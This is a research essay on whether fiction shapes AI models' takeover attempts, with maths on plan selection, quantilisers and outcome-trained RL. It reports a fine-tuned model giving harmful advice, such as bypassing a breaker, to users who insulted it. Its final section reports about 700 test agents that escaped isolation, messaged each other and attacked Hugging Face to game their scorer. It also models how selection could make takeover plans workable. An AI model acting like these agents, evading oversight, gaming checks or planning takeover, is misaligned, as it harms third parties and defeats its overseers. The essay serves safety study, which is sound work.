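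*Story Imprinting* (2026) separates motive from method more clearly, using stories about people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the character asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play a user who asked the fine-tuned model for help and insulted it halfway through. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of these conversations, compared with 0.9% when all the training stories had been benign, and it never did so when the user stayed polite.

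The test conversations covered 12 situations that did not appear in the stories. In one, a user asks about a circuit breaker that keeps tripping and later insults the model. One fine-tuned model gave careful advice until the insult, then recommended bypassing the breaker. It had learned from the stories to retaliate against rude people, but its knowledge of wiring presumably came from elsewhere.

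Stories can also pass on attitudes that no character states. In another experiment, a character's body language hinted that he or she disliked working on spreadsheets, although the character never said so and gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

How much a story influences a model depends on who the characters are. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. When it was instructed to be unhelpful and dismissive, it was more likely to copy the dismissive ones.

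If this also holds for novels, a polite conspirator would influence an assistant more than a brutal warlord would. HAL 9000, the soft-spoken computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be an especially bad influence because it is polite, capable and an AI. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* were much shorter than novels and had no clear plot. The models were also trained on thousands of similar stories at the end of their training, so a few novels among trillions of other words may have much less effect.

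When models do pick up methods, they are more likely to get them from technical writing than from stories. Transformer reports that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI security, argues for removing discussions of security measures from training data. Models would then have to work out for themselves how to get around those measures, and would make more mistakes that people could catch.

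Stories may influence models' motives more as the models become more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that the problem could become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Their training text seems to be much more negative about such AIs than about ordinary assistants.

Fiction can shape what a model attempts while teaching it little about how to succeed. Researchers have shown this for stories they added to a model's training data, and it is plausible but unproven for the science fiction already on the web.

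The danger depends on how often a model tries as well as on whether its plans would work. If a is the chance that a model attempts a takeover in some situation, and w is the chance that the attempt works, then

chance of a successful takeover = a × w

Suppose, with invented figures, that stories lower w, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, from 2% to 1%, but raise a, the chance that a model makes an attempt, from 0.1% to 1%. A successful takeover becomes five times as likely. Failed attempts become about ten times as common, and they can also do harm. For example, a secret can still come out when blackmail fails.

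## What ranking many sampled plans selects for

Sampling takes little compute, so a person or a program can collect a thousand plans, rank them and keep only the top one. When we multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it works, we leave this out and assume that each attempt uses the first plan the model writes. Whether the top-ranked plan is more workable than an average one depends on the ranking criteria.

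### A mixture of two kinds of plan

Some invented numbers for the earlier equation for average workability make this easier to follow. Suppose that f, the share of a model's plans that follow fictional patterns, is 0.8 for a certain prompt. Call these plans story-shaped, and call the rest record-shaped. Treat every plan as one that would either work or fail. If 0.1% of the story-shaped plans and 2% of the record-shaped plans would work, the workable share of all the plans is

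w = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048

or 0.48%, about one plan in 208. Record-shaped plans are only a fifth of the total, but they supply five sixths of the workable ones. Throwing out every story-shaped plan would raise the workable share to 2%. Getting beyond 2% would take a judge that can tell good record-shaped plans from bad ones.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to rank plans is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N plans and keeping the one a judge scores highest. The judge can be a person, a language model or an ordinary program.

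Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far this moves a model's outputs away from what it would normally write. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the original probability of an output y and P_N(y) is its probability after selection, then

KL = average of ln [P_N(y) / P(y)]

where the average runs over the selected outputs. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues proved that

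KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

Earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value of the divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with only two outputs, which are equally likely. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. The right-hand side is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long plans.

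The limit is about 1.4 for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million, so each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit, along with limits for other measures of distance. A cruder limit is that selection can make an output at most N times as likely, because an output with probability p has at most an Np chance of appearing among N samples.

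These limits on how far selection can move the plans hold for any judge, and the judge determines the direction. Beirami and colleagues also show that the judge will score a best-of-N output higher than a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 99% of the time for a hundred samples. The win rate could be close to that maximum even if the judge's scores are unrelated to whether a plan would work.

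### The same plans under different judges

In the invented example, suppose a judge rewards good reading and approves story-shaped plans 4.75 times as often as record-shaped ones. Then 95% of the plans it approves are story-shaped, and the workable share of those it approves is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

or about 0.2%. Choosing a plan at random would have been more than twice as good.

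A better-informed judge might be 20 times as likely to approve a plan that would work as one that would fail. Bayes' rule gives

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | works) / P(approve | fails)

The odds that a plan works are 0.0048 to 0.9952 before approval. Multiplying them by 20 gives about 0.096 to 1, so roughly 9% of the approved plans would work.

The number of samples also matters, as the next table shows. The judge that rewards good reading approves 47.5% of story-shaped plans and 10% of the others. The informed judge approves 80% of workable plans and 4% of unworkable ones. Each returns one of its approved plans at random, or any plan if it approved none. A perfect judge always returns a workable plan if the sample contains one.

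| Chance that the chosen plan works | Rewards good reading | Chooses at random | Informed judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plan sampled | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 10 plans | 0.20% | 0.48% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 100 plans | 0.20% | 0.48% | 8.7% | 38% |
| 1,000 plans | 0.20% | 0.48% | 8.8% | 99% |

With the informed judge, going from 100 samples to 1,000 barely helps. With 100 samples, the judge already approves at least one plan nearly every time, and each approved plan has the same 8.8% chance of working however many were sampled. A judge ten times as discriminating, with a ratio of 200 instead of 20, would raise that chance to about 49%. Once there are enough samples for the judge to approve something, the quality of the judge therefore matters much more than the number of samples.

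With judges that give graded scores, the effect doesn't level off in this way. The best-reading plan out of a million is likely to be even closer to a perfect thriller than the best out of a hundred, so the workable share would drift down towards 0.1%, the share among purely story-shaped plans.

A second informed judge would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, because about 66% of the plans that both approved would then work. But two language models are unlikely to be that independent. Zhou and colleagues found that models often chose the "correct" answers to one another's questions about concepts that don't exist, so a plausible invention that fools one model may well fool another.

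Nobody has measured the ratio for takeover plans. A ratio of 20 may overstate the ability of current models, since those without special training did badly at picking the better of two research ideas.

### How much the share of fiction matters

The following table shows the results for different values of f, the share of story-shaped plans, with everything else kept the same. The last two columns assume enough samples for the judge to approve at least one.

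| Story-shaped share of plans | All plans that would work | Chosen for good reading | Chosen by the informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.62% | 0.97% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.43% | 18% |
| 80% | 0.48% | 0.20% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 3.8% |

Cutting the story-shaped share from 80% to 20%, perhaps by rewording the prompt, makes a randomly chosen plan 3.4 times as likely to work. Leaving the share at 80% and using the informed judge makes the chosen plan 18 times as likely to work. So the argument from fiction could be right about f and still be a poor guide to the plan someone ends up with.

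The benefit of reducing fiction depends on how much more often record-shaped plans are workable than story-shaped ones. Here, record-shaped plans are workable 20 times as often, so replacing every story-shaped plan with a record-shaped one could improve the odds by at most a factor of 20. If both kinds were equally workable, changing f would not affect the odds.

### Quantilisers

Best-of-N selection favours the plans that the judge scores highest, including those it overrates. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious procedure called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an AI system told only to make money on the stock market. Nothing in that instruction would keep a system that maximised its profits from causing a crash.

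A quantiliser uses a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, and a score that ranks them. It picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability in the base distribution. When q is 0.1, it picks from the best 10%. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which the method depends. The top fraction has total probability q, and the quantiliser rescales it to 1 by dividing each probability by q. An event with base probability p therefore has, after selection, a probability of at most

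p / q

If one in ten million answers about a town's parking rules includes a plan to depose the council, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose such an answer at most once in 100,000 times, however badly the score is designed. Taylor derived a similar limit for harm. With q = 0.1, the expected harm from a quantiliser's actions is at most ten times that of actions drawn from the base distribution.

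The limit also applies to desirable outcomes. In the invented example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could return a workable plan at most 4.8% of the time, even if it scored plans perfectly. Best-of-N has the same limit with q = 1/N, so the perfect judge with ten samples could not exceed 4.8% either, and it reached 4.7%.

The protection also depends on the base distribution being mostly harmless. If the prompt asks for a plan to seize power, every plan in the distribution aims at seizing power, and ruling out unusual plans doesn't change that. MIRI acknowledges that the choice of distribution matters a great deal and that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If a program applied a quantiliser with q = 0.1 separately to each step of a twelve-step scheme, the limit would be a factor of ten for each step, or 10¹² overall, which is too high to offer much protection.

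Carey also worked out how the guarantee depends on the kind of error in the score. A quantiliser offers the best guarantee when the score can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. This seems to fit a judge that rewards takeover plans for reading well, since it can score an elegant plan far too high. When the score can underrate actions badly but overrate them only a little, either pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee.

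Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated games, giving each system a score that differed from the real aim. In one game, the system was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. The system trained to maximise that score leaned over and fell. A pinball system earned points without really playing by keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers. The quantilisers beat the maximisers at the real aim in all three games. With q = 0.01, they clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

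In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn suggests building a quantiliser from a language model by prompting it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a task, sampling many answers and returning the best. With one sample, the system is about as capable as a randomly chosen good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

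Taking more samples makes the system more capable, but also makes its answers less typical of the people who made the base distribution trustworthy. The best sample might come from the model playing an outstanding biologist on her best day, or from the model playing a deceptive AI that is pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantiliser becomes more capable than the underlying model only by becoming more dangerous. The method is also inefficient. Selecting the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples but yields only about log(1/q) of selection, so a bigger model would probably be a better use of compute.

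A commenter replied that the aim was to improve on systems that simply maximise a score, and that a quantiliser doesn't have to be safer than the model it samples from. The commenter thought the trade-off Jermyn described mattered less than whether the training text was safe. This seems right for takeover plans, because the training text already describes both deceptive machines and successful conspiracies.

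### Searching too hard for success

In a toy game that alignment researchers discuss, selecting for success can favour an action that almost never occurs in the base distribution. A machine has to place N bricks in a row while a human operator watches. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing. With probability p = 10⁻²⁰ it places a normal brick and also presses a button that kills the operator. A run succeeds only if the machine places a brick at every step.

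If both kinds of brick are acceptable, killing the operator hardly helps. It becomes likely among the successful runs only when N is around 10²⁰. But suppose that the operator knocks down any tower with a wobbly brick in it. A run in which the operator survives must then use a normal brick every time, while a run in which the operator dies early can use either kind from then on. That doubles the number of ways to succeed at each later step. The share of successful runs in which the operator survives is approximately

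1 / (1 + 4p × 2ᴺ)

At 65 steps, the operator dies in more than half of the successful runs, and at 75 steps in more than 99.9%. Training the machine to avoid the button doesn't help for long, because each halving of p protects the operator for only one more step.

This supports Bensinger's worry that successful plans tend to gather power, but random sampling alone couldn't find a successful plan at 75 steps, where only about one run in 10⁴² succeeds. The chance of selecting a run with a killing is at most the number of runs sampled times the probability of a killing in a single run. For a million runs, that is below one in a trillion. The danger comes from methods that reach rare successes without drawing all the failures first, and training on results may be one of them.

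Searching hard can also produce nonsense. Someone who samples five essays praising a company and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive will probably get a readable essay. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁸¹⁹ different 600-token texts, and a search through all of them for the highest rating might well return the word "good" repeated 600 times. The classifier was trained on ordinary writing, which contains nothing like that text.

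Penalizing improbable text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because repetitive text can be far more probable than any one sensible essay. If each token of a sensible 600-token essay has a probability of one half, the whole essay has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸¹. A model is very unlikely to start repeating "good", but once it has started, each further repetition may have a probability of 99%. If starting has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a repetitive text of the same length has a probability of about 10⁻³³. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such texts because sensible essays vastly outnumber them.

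For takeover plans, the equivalent of "good good good" might be a plan in which every garrison defects at once and every ministry obeys by morning. A judge that rewards confident steps and gives no weight to how other people would react could score this plan above anything a historian would write.

### Why workable plans are hard to count

One might try to assess how dangerous a model's plans are by directly measuring the share that would work. If that share is very small, plain sampling fails, as it does for other rare outputs, because the sample will probably contain no workable plans.

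The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has studied this problem for much simpler outputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the real probability of an input and r(x) is its probability in the new distribution, then

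P(rare output) = average of p(x)/r(x) over the inputs that produce it, counting all other inputs as 0

where the inputs come from the new distribution.

Suppose that angry letters about parking make up one in 100,000 real prompts, and that a tenth of them lead a model to propose deposing the council. A researcher could make half the test prompts angry letters. One test prompt in twenty would produce the proposal, and the researcher would weight each proposal by 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.00002, or one in a million, which is correct if no other prompts lead to the proposal. A few hundred samples would give a rough estimate, while sampling real prompts directly would take millions.

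This works only if the researcher can find inputs that produce the output. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code made from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. ARC therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and uses that distribution to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in the sample. In one version, the researchers split each set of activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so n samples gave n² combinations.

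*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tested its methods on tiny models with one, two or four layers. It found the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each method a budget of about 65,000. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did best overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

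Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that methods which search for inputs often estimate exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring its estimates, ARC had adjusted them using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could become six stages, with one candidate in ten passing each stage. The method searches among activations instead of texts, and it was often more accurate than ARC's n² method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, ARC's method could do better because it tends to estimate too high.

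Underestimating a takeover plan is probably worse than overestimating it for someone assessing the danger, but the reverse is true for someone choosing a plan to carry out.

All of these results concern a single token, whereas ARC gives forming and executing a plan as an example of the behaviour that really worries people. ARC suggests using another model to define complicated events, for example by counting a program as buggy if GPT-4 classifies it that way. A workable plan could be defined in the same way, but the method would then estimate how often the judge approves. The informed judge in the invented example approves 4.4% of all plans, nine times the true workable share.

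The correction for a faulty classifier, which also applied to counts of fiction, is very sensitive here to the assumed error rate. The judge wrongly approves 4% of unworkable plans, and a researcher who knows this gets the right answer, 0.48%. A researcher who believes the rate is 3.5% gets 1.1%, and one who believes it is 4.5% gets a negative estimate.

Jones and colleagues could forecast more complicated behaviours partly because they had easy ways to recognise them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In many of those tests, they measured the probability of a specific answer or keyword, but no keyword identifies a plan that would work.

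### Cheap samples and scarce checking

A small share of workable plans may still not be reassuring, because a model can easily write 10,000 plans and, at 0.48%, about 48 of them would work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) similarly found that for many math problems, correct solutions were rare but did appear among 10,000 samples. Someone who can check answers reliably can pick out these solutions, but a majority vote among the samples will usually miss them.

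The objection is correct where checking is reliable. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without ever accepting a false one, so further samples can only help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed.

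Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weaker model's programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than a single program from a stronger model. Unlimited sampling could not close that gap, because each new program that passed was as likely to be wrong as the last.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts were worth making if a wrong program did some harm. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero. Further attempts became riskier because the models solved easy tasks early, and the hard tasks that remained produced more false successes. The effect was much weaker for some models, and all the experiments involved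 programming.

Takeover plans are probably closer to the hard tasks, and a wrong choice has serious consequences for the people involved. In the invented example, an approved plan has an 8.8% chance of working, so carrying it out would be worthwhile for plotters only if failure were less than about a tenth as bad for them as success would be good. Plotters who expect prison or death if they fail would need a much better judge, though plotters with nothing to lose might not.

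Programmers can get around a weak checker by running a program and trying another if it fails. Plotters usually can't, because a failed coup removes the people who attempted it and warns everyone else. If they could keep trying, and the attempts were independent, eight approved plans would give them a better than even chance of success. The parts of a plan that someone could safely check beforehand, such as its claims about the law, are also the parts that fiction is least likely to get wrong. Checking how several thousand officers will react is much harder, and a larger sample of plans contains no more information about them.

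## What changes when models are trained on results

Ranking a model's plans doesn't change the model, so the plans it writes later will be no better. Developers can also change the model through reinforcement learning on checked outcomes. The model attempts a task, a program checks whether the attempt worked, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs tests on the code.

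When a model is trained on results, an attempt that reads well but fails gets no reward. This training can therefore teach the model to distinguish plans that would work from plans that are only plausible as stories, even if it never recognises a story as fiction. Premise 3 is that models don't make this distinction.

### Training as reweighting

In one standard form of this training, developers want a high average reward but also want the model to stay close to its original distribution. They maximise

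average reward − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the original model and β sets how much that divergence costs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible result is

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here P₀(y) is the original probability of an output y, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. According to the paper, the formula is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a correctness check.

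*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. So r(y) − β × ln[P(y)/P₀(y)] must have the same value for every output, and solving for P(y) gives the formula.

Suppose a model has to get eleven colleagues in a simulated office to agree on a meeting time, and a program checks whether all of them have accepted. The model has three ways to begin, and the reward for each is its success rate. β is 0.2, and all the figures are invented.

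| First step | Probability before | Success rate | Multiplier before rescaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the director a stirring speech, so that she wins over the others | 60% | 2% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Write to each colleague and chase those who don't reply | 30% | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| Compare everyone's calendars before proposing a time | 10% | 70% | 33 | 33% |

Training on results reduces the frequency of the speech from 60% to 7%, because the speech seldom produces a meeting. This works without telling the model that such speeches come from films. The overall success rate rises from 26% to 59%.

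The change is guaranteed only for tasks that the model tries and a program scores. If nobody scores the model's plans for a coup, they may be as likely as before to include the general's speech to the garrison. A first step with an original probability of one in a billion would also stay negligible, even if it always worked, because the multiplier can't exceed about 150 in this example. If the reward came from a judge who only read the plan, the same formula would raise the probability of whatever that judge liked.

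If a program could somehow score whole takeover plans, training could make most of the plans in the earlier mixture of story-shaped and record-shaped plans workable. With a reward of 1 for a workable plan and β at 0.1, ideal training would raise the workable share from 0.48% to about 99%. The story-shaped share would fall from 80% to about 17%, and nearly all the story-shaped plans left would be the few that work.

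### Whether training adds abilities

The formula only moves probability among outputs that the original model could already produce. Researchers disagree about whether real training does more than this.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

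pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 measures how well a model usually does, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On a hard competition, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

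Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read a base model's answers to 25 problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found a sound derivation for 24 of them. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's worked answers did widen the range of problems the small model could solve.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

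The reweighting formula doesn't predict this loss, because rewarding correct answers should raise the success rate on every problem the model can solve. The loss probably comes from the way developers train in practice. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer 85% of the time, so training usually has no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, changes that help with other problems can make the rare solution even rarer. Yue and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from the original model, as some other developers do, but adding a small penalty made pass@128 much lower.

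If the training method causes the loss, another method might avoid it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a different training objective raised pass@k above the original model's in most cases, even for very large k. On one competition, the resulting model solved three problems that neither the original nor a conventionally trained version had solved.

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including a second version of ProRL, with the reasoning models they had started from, giving each model eight attempts at each problem. Yang divided every improvement into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems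 that the starting model had finished but got wrong all eight times.

That last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems, after subtracting the corresponding score on problems that only the starting model solved. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent gains held up. In Yang's main calculation, all of ProRL's improvement in physics came from finishing in time. However, all the starting models had already learned from stronger models' reasoning, so this training may have had less left to add.

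The case that training adds new abilities is stronger when a model acts in several steps and uses the result of each step in the next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model must first search for the director's name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on such searches. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 81 of 100 such questions, up from 77 before training. Its score on mathematics, which it wasn't trained on, stayed at 84.

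After training, the model solved five of these search questions that it hadn't solved before and failed one that it had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A question that it answers once in a hundred attempts also has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64. *KARL* (2026) found a broader improvement in search agents. Their best score rose for every number of attempts, and they solved some prompts that they hadn't solved before.

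When developers apply this training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while applying it after the model had learned from worked examples only made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls it "a live argument" but firmly rejects the view that training adds new abilities, after a training run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mostly improves selection on problems the model can already solve, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

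### What each view implies for takeover plans

On the sceptical view, training only makes a model more likely to write what it could already write. Even if that is right, and a model's takeover plans come mostly from fiction, training could still favour workable plans unless they are almost absent from the original distribution. In the invented mixture, a few hundred samples would probably include a workable plan. If the training method could distinguish that plan from the others, it would make such plans common without teaching the model anything new.

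If only one plan in a trillion would work, a training run would be unlikely to sample it, and the stories would limit the model much more. How rare workable plans are therefore matters a great deal to the sceptical view, and nobody has measured it.

If training on results does add abilities, the share of fiction in the training data matters less, because a model could find a step that no author had written, keep it if it worked, and build on it. The best evidence for this comes from tasks in which the model acts, sees what happens and acts again, as anyone attempting a takeover would have to do.

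Under both views, a small change in text could also change the results greatly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers let a trained model choose a few decisive tokens in the original model's answers, and this recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. Similarly, a scheme with two bad steps out of twelve might need only a few different decisions to work, if something had taught the model which ones.

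### Plans that no text contains

The composition objection is that a model could plan a takeover without relying on text about takeovers. It could combine factual knowledge of computing, organisations and persuasion into a plan that nobody has written down.

Nearly every possible plan is missing from the training data. A scheme with twelve steps and ten ordinary ways to do each has 10¹² versions, almost as many as there are tokens in NVIDIA's English corpus. So the lack of a workable plan in the data is weak evidence that a model couldn't write one.

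Experiments on how well models combine skills they learned separately have had mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines a list of numbers to reach a target. After training on results, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than before and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before long, lopsided ones, some of which remained difficult. A scheme in which every step depends on the one before is probably more like the lopsided arrangements.

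Models seem to get better at combining things with practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. It then tested them on problems with three parts. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. One with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%.

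Training on the parts alone was less successful in *OMEGA* (2025). A model with 7 billion parameters became good at individual mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but did not reliably improve on problems that required two of those skills at once. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects. Its pass rate on tests that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. It still scored almost zero on kinds of motion that required a new idea.

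*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes its better result to how programs fit together. A programmer can join a module for gravity to a module for a moving box, while a hard mathematics problem may require new reasoning to connect two familiar methods. A takeover plan would need both kinds of combination. Its technical parts might join like modules, but those that involve people interfere with one another, because a speech that wins over the navy may alarm the army.

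The composition objection is a strong argument against the claim that a model can only repeat the schemes it has read, but it doesn't show that a model can put together a scheme that works, especially when success depends on how people react.

### Feedback on parts of a scheme

Developers don't score whole takeovers in training, because nobody can try one out or simulate one well enough. They can only score component skills, such as writing software, finding information and completing long tasks on a computer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) observes that nobody can train a model on every problem it may meet, and that rewards may be easier to design for smaller tasks.

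Suppose that training raises the chance of success for each of the ten good steps in the earlier twelve-step scheme from 80% to 95%, but does not improve the two bad steps because they depend on how strangers react. The whole scheme's chance of success would rise about sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Even if the ten good steps always succeeded, it would rise only to 1%.

This calculation would underestimate the model's abilities if training also taught general habits, such as testing an assumption before relying on it, because a model with those habits might find and replace the bad steps. Some improvements carry over to related subjects. In Yang's tests, the 16 models whose starting versions usually finished in time all became more reliable at physics, by an average of about three percentage points. Where developers had disclosed the training data, at most about 1% of it was physics.

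But mathematics and physics have a lot in common. Nobody has shown that training on equations or code makes a model better at predicting what a garrison will do. The search agents that Zhai and colleagues trained did not even improve at mathematics.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a long and complicated operation that no training run had scored as a whole. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were separate copies of the models and were supposed to work alone, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The operation shows how models trained on results behaved in a large project against real defences, though it was not an attempt to seize power.

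METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to pass their test. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. They were looking for data on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

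The investigators had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The systems tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or private data that might help, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR didn't check these tags in detail, and warns that the systems it used for its analysis were often unreliable.

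OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. It reports that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Some of the agents' language could have come from science fiction. They called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered other agents, and urged one another to sacrifice their own exercises for the good of the group. But most of what they did looked more like technical work on a large and rather disorganised project. They divided up tasks, reported failed experiments, monitored faults, apologised for false alarms and complained when others ignored requests to pause.

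Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This fits Bensinger's claim that plans tend to involve gathering resources, although here the aim was a better test score.

OpenAI attributes part of this conduct to training. Attempts to find hidden files or inspect the software that ran the tests became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of other training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, habits learned on smaller tasks carried over to a much larger operation. These explanations come only from OpenAI, as METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

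METR judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a long time to work. But this was computer work, where an agent usually finds out quickly whether a step succeeded, so it provides little evidence about steps that depend on persuading officials or soldiers.

The operation also failed at its main purpose, because the agents were wrong about the scorer. They had worked out early on how to get the correct answers, and they could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. The agents believed otherwise because they had read a factual document, the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a stricter check than the one OpenAI used. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could safely test this belief first.
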